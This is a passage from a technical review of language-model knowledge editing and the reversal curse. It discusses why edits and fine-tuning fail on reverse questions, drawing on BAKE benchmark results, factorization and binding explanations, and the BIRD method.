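| SUIT (both) | 99.7% | 90.3% | 74.2% |

Nearly all of the improvement on other subjects comes from restricting the key. On prompts about those subjects, shared features accounted for 68% of MEMIT's effect and 81% of AlphaEdit's, but only 2% of SUIT's, measured by squared length in the first edited layer. In a sample news article unrelated to the edits, the edits disturbed the model most at the last tokens of names, such as "ner" in "Donner".

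These results seem to conflict with the claim in *Beyond the Covariance Trap* that keys for different subjects are almost perpendicular. Replacing C with the identity matrix seemed safe in that paper, since RoSE scored 63.3% on locality in Qwen, close to MEMIT-Merge's 63.8%. The conflict may arise because an overlap too small to matter for one edit adds up over 1,000 edits.

SUIT makes the key even more specific to the subject, which gives no reason to expect fewer leaks into other facts about Chrome. The restricted value might reduce those leaks, but the scores above don't test for them. Park and colleagues found that SUIT did as well as or better than the other methods they tried on RippleEdits, so the narrower key apparently didn't make an edit's consequences harder to reach. But comparing editing methods doesn't show that those consequences reliably follow.

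### How much a subject-based key explains

The key at the last subject token mostly encodes the subject, which explains two kinds of error. An edit to Reus's citizenship also affects a question about his wife, because both questions produce the same key. An edit stored under the key for "Paris" should affect the question about the Eiffel Tower but doesn't, because nothing in that question produces this key in the early layers.

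A paraphrase that changes only the words after the subject's name leaves the key unchanged. "Paris is the capital of" and "Paris is the political center of which country?" give the same key at "Paris" because the causal mask hides the later words from that position. If an edit works for the first prompt and fails for the second, the cause must lie in the value or the later layers.

Leaks into other relations also depend on how the value is found, not just on the key. MEMIT-Merge can make one value produce different answers for different relations, so the later layers can distinguish between relations. ROME's search does little to encourage this, because it rewards the new object after one kind of prompt and otherwise penalises changes only on prompts like "Paris is a". A search that also penalised changes to the answers about the river and the mayor might reduce leaks with the same key.

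Multi-hop failures also depend on depth. When a model works out that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, the resulting vector may resemble the one at a written "Paris", but even if it matches the edit's key, it can't trigger an edit in layers the computation has already passed.

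## Why training on a fact does not teach its reverse

A ROME edit would work in only one direction no matter how the model stored its facts, so the answer "London" is weak evidence about storage. Ordinary training is a better test because nobody picks a layer or computes a key.

### Invented celebrities

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on facts about people who don't exist. GPT-4 made up the names and descriptions, so GPT-3 could not have met them before. There were three groups of 30 facts:

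- In one group the name came first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'".
- In another the description came first, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne".
- In the last group each fact appeared in both orders, in separate documents. The team used these only for training, to show the model that facts can appear either way round.

The team wrote 30 paraphrases of each fact in each order it used, then tested the model with prompts it hadn't seen. The largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, gave the exact answer this often:

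| Order in training | Prompt in the same order | Prompt in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50.0% is low partly because a long description is harder to reproduce word for word than a name.

An exact-match score of zero could hide a weak association, so the team also gave the model descriptions from the name-first group and compared the probability of the correct name with that of a random name from the training set. Across four model sizes, with three runs of each, they found no significant difference. The correct name was slightly less probable in 11 of the 12 runs, possibly because the random names included some that the model had learned to produce after other descriptions.

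Berglund and colleagues varied the training settings, repeated the test on Llama-7B, and enlarged the dataset to 40,000 documents, but nothing they tried made a model generalize to the reverse direction. After training on the larger dataset, the smallest GPT-3 model scored 99.9% on description-first facts in the trained direction and 0.0% in reverse. People also find it harder to recall a sequence backwards, but the researchers know of no human failure as complete as this.

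A model shouldn't reverse every sentence, since "Alice likes Bob" doesn't imply that Bob likes Alice. Berglund and colleagues therefore describe the problem as partly a failure to learn from patterns in text. Writers who state a fact in one order often state it in the other too, so a good learner trained on one order would give the reversed sentence at least a slightly higher probability.

### Real people and real training text

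The same team asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 celebrities. It answered 79% of these questions, which gave 1,573 pairs of parent and child. When the team named the parent and asked for a child, GPT-4 gave the celebrity for only 33% of the pairs, even though one correct answer in ten attempts counted as a success. A chart in the paper gives 28%, perhaps because it averages over the attempts. For example, GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not name her son when given her name.

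The gap is wider than the difference between 79% and 33%, because the pairs include only parents whom GPT-4 had already named. But this comparison is weaker evidence than the results on invented facts, since outsiders don't know which orders appeared in GPT-4's training data. GPT-4 may also have learned to avoid questions about private individuals. That can't be the whole explanation, because Llama-1 models without such training were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

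In *The Factorization Curse*, Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Mistral 7B on Wikipedia passages, which are real text whose order they knew, and asked it about pairs of entities mentioned in each passage. The model correctly answered 21% of questions that followed the order of the passage and 5.2% of those that reversed it. It had scored about the same on the reversed questions when fine-tuning began, so it probably learned little or nothing in that direction.

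Influence functions provide evidence from pretraining. They estimate how much a model's output would change if a particular example had more weight in training. Roughly, they compare the gradient of the example with the gradient of the output, corrected for the curvature of the loss. Grosse, Bae and colleagues applied them to models with up to 52 billion parameters in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023).

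According to Berglund and colleagues' summary of the work, training examples in the same order as the prompt and its answer had far more influence than examples in the opposite order. For the prompt "The first President of the United States was", with the answer "George Washington", text that puts Washington's name before the office seems to help only by making the name more likely in general. The pattern also held for translation from English to Mandarin, where examples with the Mandarin first had much less influence. These estimates rely on several approximations and come from private models, but producing them does not require invented facts or fine-tuning.

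The scores for GPT-3 and GPT-4 are out of date. A newer model that can name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son would not refute the finding, because the example has presumably appeared online in both orders since 2023. Testing with invented facts avoids this problem. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) fine-tuned Gemma-3 4B, a model from 2025, on three sets of invented facts, including facts about fictional celebrities. With ordinary next-token training, the model still scored near 0% on reverse questions, although the training data showed other facts in both directions. Gemma-3 4B is small, so this is only indirect evidence about frontier models, but larger versions of GPT-3 did no better than smaller ones.

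Large models answer many reverse questions correctly because their training text states the fact in both orders. Rare facts are less likely to appear in both orders, so Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues expect the reversal problem to persist even when models train on trillions of tokens (*Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, 2024).

### When the prompt contains the fact or the name

The same models can reverse a fact when it is in their prompt. Berglund and colleagues gave GPT-3 three worked examples followed by an invented statement, then asked for the statement in the other order. Every model size scored 100%, except the smallest, which scored 96.7% in one of the two directions.

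If the prompt says that Paris is the capital of England and then asks for the capital of England, attention can copy "Paris" from the earlier sentence, so the model doesn't have to retrieve the name from its weights. Very small models may still fail. *Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts* (2025) describes such reversal errors in models of GPT-2's size, with prompts about fathers and sons.

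A prompt can also contain the name without stating the fact, as in a multiple-choice question. In *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024) trained six chat models with 7 to 13 billion parameters on the name-first and description-first celebrity facts, then tested them with open questions and four-option multiple-choice questions. The table gives the range of scores across the six models. Random guessing would score 25% on the multiple-choice questions. Scores on the open questions measure how many words of the right answer appear in the response.

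| Order in training | Question gives | Open question | Four options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name first | Name | 91.5–97.4% | 65.3–74.7% |
| Name first | Description | 0.3–3.9% | 64.8–78.3% |
| Description first | Name | 4.9–11.1% | 24.2–28.2% |
| Description first | Description | 84.6–94.2% | 22.3–31.4% |

After name-first training, the models could pick the right name for a description from a list of options, although they could not produce it. A model can do this by recalling the description for each name, which is the direction it was trained in, and comparing it with the question. The result therefore doesn't require any grasp that the name and description are equivalent. Lin and colleagues interpret it differently, as evidence that the models understand the equivalence and only have trouble recalling the fact backwards.

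The models in the last row, trained with descriptions first, could name the composer of "Abyssal Melodies" when asked directly, yet they did little better than guess when the name was one of four options. Lin and colleagues attribute this to a bias towards starting recall from names. The options prompt the model to start from the names, but description-first training doesn't teach it to recall a description from a name.

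To check this, they asked four of the models to write down the most relevant fact before answering. The recalled fact began with a name in 70% to 100% of cases. One model that had learned about Uriah Hawthorne wrote that Xavier Pendleton composed "Abyssal Melodies" and then chose Pendleton. The result also counts against the simpler explanation that the models just pick the name that occurred near the description in training, because description-first training should then have worked equally well.

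Neither longer training nor practice on multiple-choice questions about other people removed the bias, and its cause is unclear. The bias explains why some word orders in training text are more useful than others, but not why the reverse association is missing.

### What the training objective rewards

One explanation of the missing association is that training never asks for it. For a text of two tokens, an autoregressive model learns to maximise

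log p(x₁, x₂) = log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁)

By the rules of probability, log p(x₁, x₂) equals both log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) and log p(x₂) + log p(x₁ | x₂). Kitouni and colleagues call each way of splitting it up a factorization. A text of D tokens has D! factorizations, one for each order in which a model could predict the tokens. Training uses only the left-to-right order, so a model can predict perfectly in that order and still be wrong in any other. They call this the factorization curse, and the reversal curse is one instance of it.

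If x₁ is "Paris" and x₂ is "England", minimizing the loss makes "England" more likely after "Paris". It makes "Paris" more likely only as a first word, regardless of what comes next. This fits the influence-function result, in which text in the opposite order only made the answer more likely in general.

Kitouni and colleagues tested the idea on made-up pairs of token strings. A standard model scored 100% forwards and 0% backwards. Adding a copy of each text with all its tokens reversed didn't help, because that also reverses the tokens inside each name. A model trained on such copies would learn to produce "nea", "Men", "ro", "Piet", which doesn't help it write "Pietro Mennea". When the team reversed the order of the strings but kept each string intact, the model solved the task.

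Models that learn to fill in a varying share of hidden tokens do much better on reverse questions. On 10,000 invented biographies, such a model found the person's name from a birth date 68% of the time, compared with 0% for next-token training. The two models also had different architectures, but the reported results were consistent when every objective used the same architecture. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) also found a large gap on a reverse task between GLM, which learns by filling in blanks and scored about 80%, and Llama, which scored 0%. That comparison is weaker evidence about the training objective because the two models differ in other ways too.

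Coda-Forno and colleagues trained models to restore hidden parts of a sentence, then repeated the training without ever hiding A. The models still learned to predict other parts of the sentence from the words on both sides, but reverse accuracy on the fictional celebrities fell from 86.4% to 0% in BERT and from 45.0% to 0% in Gemma.

This is strong evidence that A has to be a target at some point, but it isn't a full explanation. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (Jeon, Shin and colleagues, 2026) points out that filling the gap in "___ is B" differs from completing "B is ___". Some mechanism inside the model must transfer what it learns at one position to the other, and the training objective alone doesn't specify that mechanism.

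### A two-token example

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*, track how the weights change during training. Their simplest model uses a matrix Θ to predict the next token from a single token. If each token has its own coordinate, the entry Θ(x, y) is the score of token y after token x, and a softmax turns each row into probabilities.

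Suppose the vocabulary has four tokens. With invented numbers, the model starts out preferring "France" after "Paris" and "London" after "England". One training step on the pair (Paris, England), with a step size of 4, gives:

| Input | Score of Paris | Score of London | Score of England | Score of France |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris, before | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Paris, after | −0.17 | −0.17 | 3.83 | −0.48 |
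| England, before | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| England, after | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The probability of "England" after "Paris" rises from 4% to 95%. The probabilities after "England" don't change, with "Paris" at 4% and "London" at 87%. The loss on this pair depends only on the row for "Paris", so its gradient for the row for "England" is exactly zero, no matter how many steps we train on the pair.

Real token vectors overlap a little. If x and y are the vectors for Paris and England, the score of y after x is xᵀΘy. A gradient step of size η then changes the reverse score, yᵀΘx, by

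η · (x·y) · ((y − ȳ)·x)

where ȳ is the average of all token vectors, weighted by their probabilities after "Paris". In many dimensions, unrelated vectors are nearly perpendicular, so x·y is close to zero and the change is tiny. The gradient product that predicts how an edit spreads has the same form, the similarity of two inputs times the similarity of two desired outputs.

Zhu and colleagues prove a similar result for a one-layer transformer, under assumptions that include starting with all weights at zero. The probability of the trained direction approaches 1, but the probability of the reverse never exceeds 1/M, where M is the vocabulary size. This holds even if the training data include other pairs in both directions.

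The proof is limited to this one-layer model, whose prediction depends only on the entity in the prompt and not on the relation. Such a model can memorise pairs but can't represent a general rule for reversing them, so it can't learn one. A 24-layer model could in principle represent such a rule. The team trained one on 200 pairs, with 140 in both directions and 60 in only one. For those 60, the missing direction never became more likely than under a uniform random guess.

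In a deep model, the causal mask creates the same asymmetry. When a model trains on "Paris is the capital of England.", the loss on the word "England" changes MLP weights through the keys at "Paris" and the other words before "England". The key at "England" is used only to predict what follows, which here is a full stop. Like a ROME edit, training on this sentence therefore stores nothing about Paris under England's key. Berglund and colleagues suggest a similar explanation, in which an update on "A is B" may add information about B to the representation of A, but need not add information about A to the representation of B, because the update doesn't depend on predicting A from B later.

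### The same entity as subject and as object

Wang and Sun (2025) report in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* that a standard transformer can learn from experience with other facts to reverse a new one, which should be impossible if the explanation above is complete. They used GPT-2's ordinary next-token setup, except that they gave each entity and relation a single learnable vector instead of a name made of tokens.

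Wang and Sun trained the models on thousands of facts in both directions, and on further facts about other entities in only one, then tested the missing direction. They scored each answer as 1 divided by its rank, so an answer in second place earns 0.5. Models with 1 to 18 layers averaged between 0.81 and 0.98. These are the best scores at any point in training, so they slightly overstate performance, but they are far above chance.

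Then they gave each entity a two-token name, like a first name and a surname, with ten entities sharing each token. Accuracy on the missing direction fell to 0.0% regardless of the model's depth.

Wang and Sun attribute the difference to what they call a binding problem. When a name is in the prompt, the model builds a representation of the entity in its lower layers, but when the entity is the answer, the representation forms in the upper layers, before the model turns it into words. Nothing in training forces the two representations to match, so what a model learns about Paris as a subject may have no connection to Paris as an answer. Using the same vectors for tokens at input and output didn't help, so the mismatch must involve whole entities rather than single tokens.

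They identify a further problem, which they call entanglement. Let α and β be the activations that an MLP layer computes for two names, and let a and b be the entity representations it produces from them. If a training step uses both names, a changes by

Δa = −η‖α‖² · ∂L/∂a − η(α·β) · ∂L/∂b

where L is the loss. The last term is an unwanted contribution from the other entity, and it grows with the overlap between the names' activations. Two people with similar names can therefore disturb each other's records during learning.

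To test both ideas, Wang and Sun built a model that directly predicts the next entity's representation and represents an entity the same way whether it is the subject or the object. When names were two tokens long, the model learned to reverse facts well above chance. It did worse with more layers and with more entities sharing each name token, as the entanglement account predicts. Adding a memory layer that kept the names separate improved it considerably, but adding the same layer to a standard transformer didn't help. The mismatch between subject and object representations therefore seems to be the more basic obstacle. Wang and Sun had to tell the model where each entity is, so the design tests the explanation more than it offers a practical remedy.

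Wang and Sun's success with single vectors appears to contradict the 24-layer result from Zhu and colleagues, who also used one token per entity. The most obvious difference is scale. Zhu and colleagues showed their model 140 pairs in both directions, while Wang and Sun used between 2,500 and 100,000 entities and trained for up to 3 million steps. A model may need far more than 140 examples to learn a general rule.

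### What would separate the explanations

These accounts all predict that training on a single sentence about A won't make A more likely after B. They differ on whether a model could learn to reverse facts in general and apply that to a new fact. The two-token argument suggests that it can't, while the binding account allows it if the model represents an entity the same way in both roles. The experiment with single vectors favours the binding account, at least for small models and artificial facts.

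The model that predicts entity representations provides less decisive evidence, because it also changes the training objective. A cleaner test would keep next-token prediction, use ordinary names, and add only a penalty for representing an entity differently as subject and as object. If the model could then answer reverse questions, the mismatch would be the main obstacle; otherwise, the objective would matter for some other reason. Training the 24-layer model on thousands of pairs instead of 140 would show whether the difference in scale explains the conflicting results.

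It is also unclear whether a model that answers in both directions stores the fact once or twice. Coda-Forno and colleagues compared internal vectors for a fact and its reverse in models that had learned to answer both ways. The vectors were far apart, and a linear classifier given the difference between two vectors could not reliably tell whether they came from a fact and its reverse or from a fact and certain other facts. The team takes this as a sign of separate storage.

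The evidence is suggestive but not strong, because each vector came from the position where the model predicts the missing name, which is B for the forward question and A for the reverse. Even a model with a single record of the fact would need different vectors there to produce different names.

A more direct test would be to change the forward answer and then ask the reverse question. If the reverse answer also changed, the two directions would have to share something. If it didn't, a ROME-style edit wouldn't show whether they share anything, because such edits work in only one direction.

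## Reverse questions put to edited models

*Untying the Reversal Curse via Bidirectional Language Model Editing* (Ma, Gu and colleagues, 2023) introduced BAKE (Bidirectional Assessment for Knowledge Editing), the benchmark that contains the Paris edit. Xu and colleagues later revised it and added newer models and editing methods. Berglund and colleagues used invented celebrities with no earlier facts attached to them, but BAKE uses real entities, so the model usually already has an answer to the reverse question that the edit must replace.

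### How BAKE is built

BAKE sorts relations into four classes, a scheme from earlier work on knowledge graphs:

| Class | Example | Subjects per object | Reverse tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one | (Paris, capital of, France) | One | Open question and judgment |
| One-to-many | (Apple, developed, iPhone) | One | Open question and judgment |
| Many-to-one | (*The Trial*, author, Kafka) | Several | Judgment only |
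| Many-to-many | (an actor, appeared in, a film) | Several | Judgment only |

In the last two classes, an open question has several true answers, so Ma and colleagues ask only for a yes-or-no judgment on a sentence that names both entities.

BAKE has two parts. BAKE-Q&J contains 4,694 edits over 25 relations from the first two classes, each with one open reverse question and one judgment question. BAKE-J contains 3,184 edits over 20 relations from the other two classes, with judgment questions only. The facts come from Wikidata, and ChatGPT wrote the sentence templates for both directions.

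The team creates an edit by taking two true facts with the same relation, (s, r, o) and (s\*, r, o\*), and giving the first subject the second fact's object. For example, (Paris, capital of, France) and (London, capital of, England) produce the edit "Paris is the capital of England." The second subject, s\* (here London), is the old answer to the reverse question.

Another edit marries Hazel Hawke, whose husband was the Australian prime minister Bob Hawke, to Norodom Sihanouk, a former king of Cambodia:

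| Test | Prompt | Old answer | Answer wanted after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalization | The spouse of Hazel Hawke is | Bob Hawke | Norodom Sihanouk |
| Locality | The spouse of Blanche d'Alpuget is | Bob Hawke | Bob Hawke |
| Reverse question | Norodom Sihanouk, who is the spouse of | Sihanouk's real wife | Hazel Hawke |
| Reverse judgment | Whether Norodom Sihanouk is the spouse of Hazel Hawke? | No | Yes |

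Before editing, the team checks that the model gives the old answer to the reverse question and not the new one, and discards the edit if it doesn't. Every unedited model therefore scores zero on both reverse tests, and an edited model gets no credit for answers it would have given before the edit. Because the filter depends on what each model knows, different models are probably tested on somewhat different edits, so small differences between their scores mean little.

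### Scores in both directions

After AlphaEdit edited LLaMA-3 8B, the model gave the new object for 98.45% of the BAKE-Q&J edits, but it answered the reverse question with the right subject for 0.88%, at most about 41 of the 4,694 edits. It answered "yes" to 30.24% of the judgment questions.

Xu and colleagues found the same gap with methods that work quite differently. Fine-tuning here means ordinary gradient descent on a single layer, with a limit on how far the weights may move. MEND trains a second network to convert a fine-tuning gradient into a small weight update. GRACE and WISE store edits in an added memory, GRACE in a codebook of activations and WISE in a trainable module. These are the scores for LLaMA-2 7B on BAKE-Q&J:

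| Method | Edited prompt | Paraphrases | Locality | Reverse question | Reverse judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 97.9% | 90.5% | 33.1% | 0.3% | 8.1% |
| MEND | 90.8% | 71.6% | 40.6% | 0.5% | 10.2% |
| MEMIT | 99.7% | 97.2% | 60.9% | 0.2% | 29.9% |
| ROME | 99.4% | 95.3% | 65.8% | 0.3% | 41.1% |
| AlphaEdit | 99.1% | 92.9% | 72.2% | 0.8% | 37.6% |
| GRACE | 98.1% | 28.9% | 99.8% | 2.5% | 41.9% |
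| WISE | 99.7% | 88.4% | 100.0% | 3.1% | 43.9% |

On GPT-J, the same seven methods scored between 0.2% and 4.7% on the reverse question. Only in-context editing, which puts the new fact in the prompt and changes no weights, did much better.

An edit can make partial progress and still score zero. If it raised "Paris" from 0.1% to 20% after "What is the capital of England?" but left "London" at 60%, it would score zero despite partly working. To check for this, Ma and colleagues compared average log probabilities on the reverse questions before and after editing LLaMA-2 7B. With every method they tried, the new answer's probability stayed about the same or fell. The old answer's probability also hardly changed, with one exception. A few edits may have helped without raising the average, but a general improvement that fell just short of changing the scores is unlikely. Berglund and colleagues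 had found much the same after fine-tuning.

The exception was KN, which finds individual MLP neurons associated with a fact and changes their values. In the 2023 version of BAKE, KN scored 41.08% on reverse questions with GPT-J, far above anything else tested. But Ma and colleagues counted a reverse answer as correct if the new subject was merely more probable than the old one. By the same kind of comparison, KN succeeded on only 38.99% of the edited prompts, and the unedited model already succeeded on 22.92% of them.

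The log probabilities for LLaMA-2, where KN scored 12.70%, suggest an explanation for the 41%. KN made the new answer less probable there and closed most of the gap between the new and old answers. A model damaged this way can rank "Paris" above "London" while giving almost no probability to either, so it would be a mistake to cite the 41% as a success at reversal.

Xu and colleagues, who use a stricter top-answer rule, leave KN out of their comparison. For fine-tuning, MEND, MEMIT and ROME on GPT-J and LLaMA-2 7B, every test score changed by less than two percentage points between the two versions. This is surprising, because a stricter rule should have lowered at least some scores, and it suggests that the two rules may differ less in practice than their definitions imply. The conclusion about reverse questions doesn't depend on this, because even under the more lenient rule ROME scored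 0.26% on LLaMA-2, meaning the old answer stayed ahead of the new one after almost every edit.

### What a "yes" shows

The judgment scores are much higher than the scores on open questions, but they don't necessarily show that edited models have partly learned the reverse fact. The prompt "Whether the capital of England is Paris?" contains the word "Paris". At that word, the edited layer can receive a key close to k\* and add the installed vector. Later layers then have a representation of Paris linked to England, which matches the earlier mention of England in the prompt and could make "yes" more likely.

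On this account, the model uses the edit in the forward direction. The chat models that Lin and colleagues trained on names followed by descriptions could do something similar when the name was among the options of a multiple-choice question. The account is inferred from how edits work, and Ma and colleagues did not measure how strongly their judgment prompts trigger an edit.

Some of the scores fit the inference. On LLaMA-2 7B, the three methods that write to the subject's key scored between 30% and 41%, while fine-tuning and MEND scored 8% and 10%. Ma and colleagues noticed this difference and suggested that gradient updates are short-sighted, but a trigger at the subject's name would also explain it.

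GRACE's results don't fit this explanation well. Its edits worked on only 28.9% of paraphrases, which also name the subject, yet the edited model output "yes" on 41.9% of the judgment questions. GRACE barely changes the model's output on unrelated prompts, and the unedited model scored zero on these questions, so it is unclear why there were so many "yes" answers. This is a reason to be careful with the judgment scores in general.

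A simpler problem is that the right answer to every judgment question is "yes", so an edit that makes the model more likely to say "yes" to anything will raise the score. The filter makes this worse, because a score that starts at zero can only go up, whatever disturbs the model. BAKE has no matching questions whose right answer is "no", such as whether the capital of England is Marseille, so we can't tell a model that has learned the new fact from one that just says "yes" more often.

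A bias towards "no" could distort the scores the opposite way. A control would be to ask the question in the order of the edit, "Is Paris the capital of England?" If edited models did as badly on it as on the reverse question, the cause would be the yes-or-no format rather than the direction of the question.

There is some evidence for this. Liu and colleagues found that edited models did much worse when asked whether the new fact was true. Hase and colleagues saw a similar failure in an 83-million-parameter model they had trained from scratch on artificial sentences about Wikidata entities, some of which ended in "is true" or "is false". After an edit that gave Grace Stone Coates a new university, the model completed the sentence with the new university but did not come to favour "is true" after the same statement. The model had apparently never learned what "true" means, so this result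 alone is weak evidence about larger models.

Xu and colleagues extended the judgment test from facts about entities to definitions of concepts. They edited a concept's definition and then asked the model to judge the reversed statement:

| Model | Method | New definition produced | Reverse judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 99.7% | 9.9% |
| GPT-J | ROME | 99.2% | 30.7% |
| LLaMA-2 7B | MEMIT | 97.0% | 32.0% |
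| LLaMA-2 7B | ROME | 99.8% | 35.2% |
| LLaMA-3 8B | Fine-tuning | 50.4% | 11.2% |
| LLaMA-3 8B | MEMIT | 97.5% | 34.2% |
| LLaMA-3 8B | ROME | 98.1% | 36.6% |

They attribute the low reverse scores to concepts being abstract, which may lead a model to encode them across broad representations rather than in local associations. But the scores for ordinary facts are about as low. On the BAKE-Q&J facts, MEMIT scored 12.9% with GPT-J and 29.9% with LLaMA-2 7B, and ROME scored 34.1% and 41.1%. Whatever limits these judgments seems to affect concepts and entities alike, so concepts don't need a separate explanation. The test also has no open questions, so it can't show whether a model could produce the concept from its new definition.

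### Methods that don't use the subject's key

ROME's formula explains why a ROME edit fails on the reverse question. But fine-tuning, MEND, GRACE and WISE don't compute a key at the last subject token, and none of them scored above 3.1% on reverse questions with LLaMA-2 7B, so the subject's key can't be the only cause. This is also an inference, because the BAKE experiments compare whole methods and don't vary the key alone.

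All these methods learn the edit from a prompt in which the subject comes first and the object is the target. With fine-tuning, this causes the same one-way learning as ordinary training.

GRACE leaves the weights unchanged, but its edits can also fail to carry over to reverse questions. It applies a stored edit when the model's current activation is close to one in the codebook, and the activation for "What is the capital of England?" may not resemble the one for "Paris is the capital of". GRACE's poor results on paraphrases suggest that the match has to be quite close. We could call the stored activation a key in a wider sense, tied to the prompt instead of the subject. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* makes the same general point about models that see context on both sides, where an update fitted to one key can still fail to activate from the reverse query.

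The fault may also lie in the model being edited. Hase and colleagues point out that when an edit fails to spread, there are at least three suspects:

- The editing method may be inadequate.
- The model may be unable to keep its statements consistent.
- The model may be imitating the text it was trained on, with no aim of consistency at all.

BAKE can't separate the effect of the editing method from that of the model, because every model it tests is autoregressive and presumably has the reversal curse before editing. Changing the model while keeping the editing method fixed would be more informative. *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing* (2025) does this and reports that edits carried over to the reverse fact only in models that had learned a particular relational structure. This is evidence that the editing algorithm isn't the only cause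 of the failure.

### An earlier test with higher scores

A test from before BAKE gave much better results for the same methods. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Editing Large Language Models*, edited GPT-J with facts from zsRE and asked 385 reverse questions, which GPT-4 had written. In the table, the BAKE scores come from the 2023 version, with its lenient rule:

| Method | Reverse questions from zsRE | Reverse questions from BAKE |
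|---|---|---|
| ROME | 46.4% | 2.8% |
| MEMIT | 47.7% | 0.2% |
| Fine-tuning | 8.1% | 0.7% |
| MEND | 0.0% | 0.9% |

ROME and MEMIT did about as well on the larger GPT-NeoX, scoring 49.0% and 49.2%. Yao and colleagues still concluded that most methods edit a relation in only one direction, but a reader who saw only these scores might think ROME solves almost half the problem.

The filter is probably the most important difference. Yao and colleagues report no reverse score for the unedited model, so we can't tell how much of the 46.4% came from the edit.

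Their questions may also have been easier to guess. The team picked relations by hand and searched for words such as "spouse", "father" and "sister", so many questions were about families, whose members tend to share names. In two of the examples they gave GPT-4 as a guide, the reverse questions ask for the child of Richard Seymour (Jane Seymour) and the sister of Marian Clairmont (Claire Clairmont). A model can copy the surname from the question. Copying would raise the score considerably if each correct token earned credit, but would help much less if the whole answer had to be correct, as their formula appears to require.

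Other features of the test should have lowered the scores. One edit changes the father of Nebaioth, a biblical figure, from Ishmael to Babur, the first Mughal emperor. The reverse question is "Who is the son of Babur?", and the expected answer is Nebaioth. But Babur had several sons, so his son Humayun would still be a correct answer after the edit. BAKE would treat this relation as many-to-one and test it only by judgment.

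The two tests differ in too many ways to isolate one reason for the gap. BAKE gives better evidence of what an edit adds because its scores start from a known baseline of zero.

### Whether the reverse answer should change

These tests assume that a successful edit should change the reverse answer. The survey *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2023) likewise lists the reversed relation among the logically related edits that should follow from the original one. But the Paris edit only adds the claim that Paris is the capital of England, not the claim that London isn't.

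The judgment question needs no further assumption. If Paris is the capital of England, then "yes" is the right answer to "Is the capital of England Paris?", whatever happens to London. The open question is different because it asks the model to choose. Consider three statements:

1. Paris is the capital of England.
2. London is the capital of England.
3. A country has only one capital.

The statements can't all be true, so a model that accepts the first must give up one of the others. In the classical theory of belief revision, which Hase and colleagues take as background, an agent should give up the beliefs that explain and inform the least. Dropping the second statement removes one fact about England, whereas dropping the third changes what the model can infer about every country. So "Paris" is the better answer, but it follows from the edit together with a general belief about capitals.

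A model might reasonably hold the weaker belief that England now has two capitals, since South Africa has three, and go on answering "London". Hase and colleagues argue that we can't judge a model's response to new information without knowing its background beliefs, and they knew of no work on editing that had checked those beliefs.

The problem is worse because an editing method typically receives only a prompt and a new answer, with no source or surrounding conversation. An edit that makes Paris the capital of the United Kingdom would look the same whether Parliament had moved there or Paris had become a second seat of government. A person who read about the move would stop calling London the capital, but after reading about a second seat, they might call both cities capitals.

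One way to supply the missing premise is to classify the relation as one-to-one. If each object can have only one subject, the new subject has to replace the old one. This works only if the classification is correct. Hase and colleagues criticise CounterFact for treating Tom Hanks's profession as having a single answer, when a Google search listed 13.

BAKE has a similar weakness. One of its edits makes Sihanouk the husband of Hazel Hawke, and it comes with a locality question about Blanche d'Alpuget, who also married Bob Hawke. Both women are correct answers to the question of whom Bob Hawke married, so "spouse" is one-to-one only at a given time. Even if Sihanouk had married Hazel Hawke, his real wife could still be a correct answer to the reverse question.

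Even if the relation is strictly one-to-one, the edit doesn't determine which city becomes the capital of France. BAKE's reverse questions never test this because they start from the new object, England, rather than the old one, France.

So an edited model that answers "London" isn't always making a logical mistake, and some of BAKE's open questions are probably unfair. But this doesn't explain a success rate below 1%, since many of the relations allow only one answer, and it doesn't explain the log probabilities. Even if London and Paris were both capitals of England, a model that had learned the new fact should give "Paris" a higher probability than it did before the edit, and on average the edited models did not.

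## Attempts to edit both directions at once

Ma and colleagues, who introduced BAKE in 2023, proposed a remedy in the same paper. Their method, BIRD (Bidirectionally Inversible Relationship Modeling), is a version of ROME with a different search for the new value v\*. It borrows an assumption from earlier work on knowledge graphs, that the vector for a subject plus the vector for a relation lands near the vector for the object:

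s + r ≈ o

For the Paris edit, Paris plus "capital of" should land near England, and England plus the inverse relation, "has as its capital", should land near Paris. BIRD adds four objectives based on this assumption to the loss that ROME minimises, so that the search takes both directions into account. Two coefficients, α and β, set the weight of the new objectives, with different values for each model. (This α is unrelated to the trigger strength α(k).)

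The assumption suits one-to-one relations, such as capitals, better than relations in which several subjects share an object. If *The Trial* plus "author" and *The Castle* plus "author" both give approximately Kafka's vector, the two novels must have nearly the same vector. The method also needs sentences that consist of one subject, then a relation, then one object, as *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* points out.

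BIRD barely changed scores on reverse questions. On LLaMA-2 7B, ROME scored 0.26% and BIRD 0.28%, or one more success per 5,000 edits. On GPT-2 XL the score fell from 3.44% to 2.91%, and on LLaMA-1 from 0.20% to 0.10%. These scores use the lenient 2023 rule. The judgment score on LLaMA-2 7B rose more, from 40.78% to 42.72%. But a judgment question includes the word "Paris", so a slightly better value at "Paris" could produce that gain without any reverse recall.

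### Why a better value doesn't help

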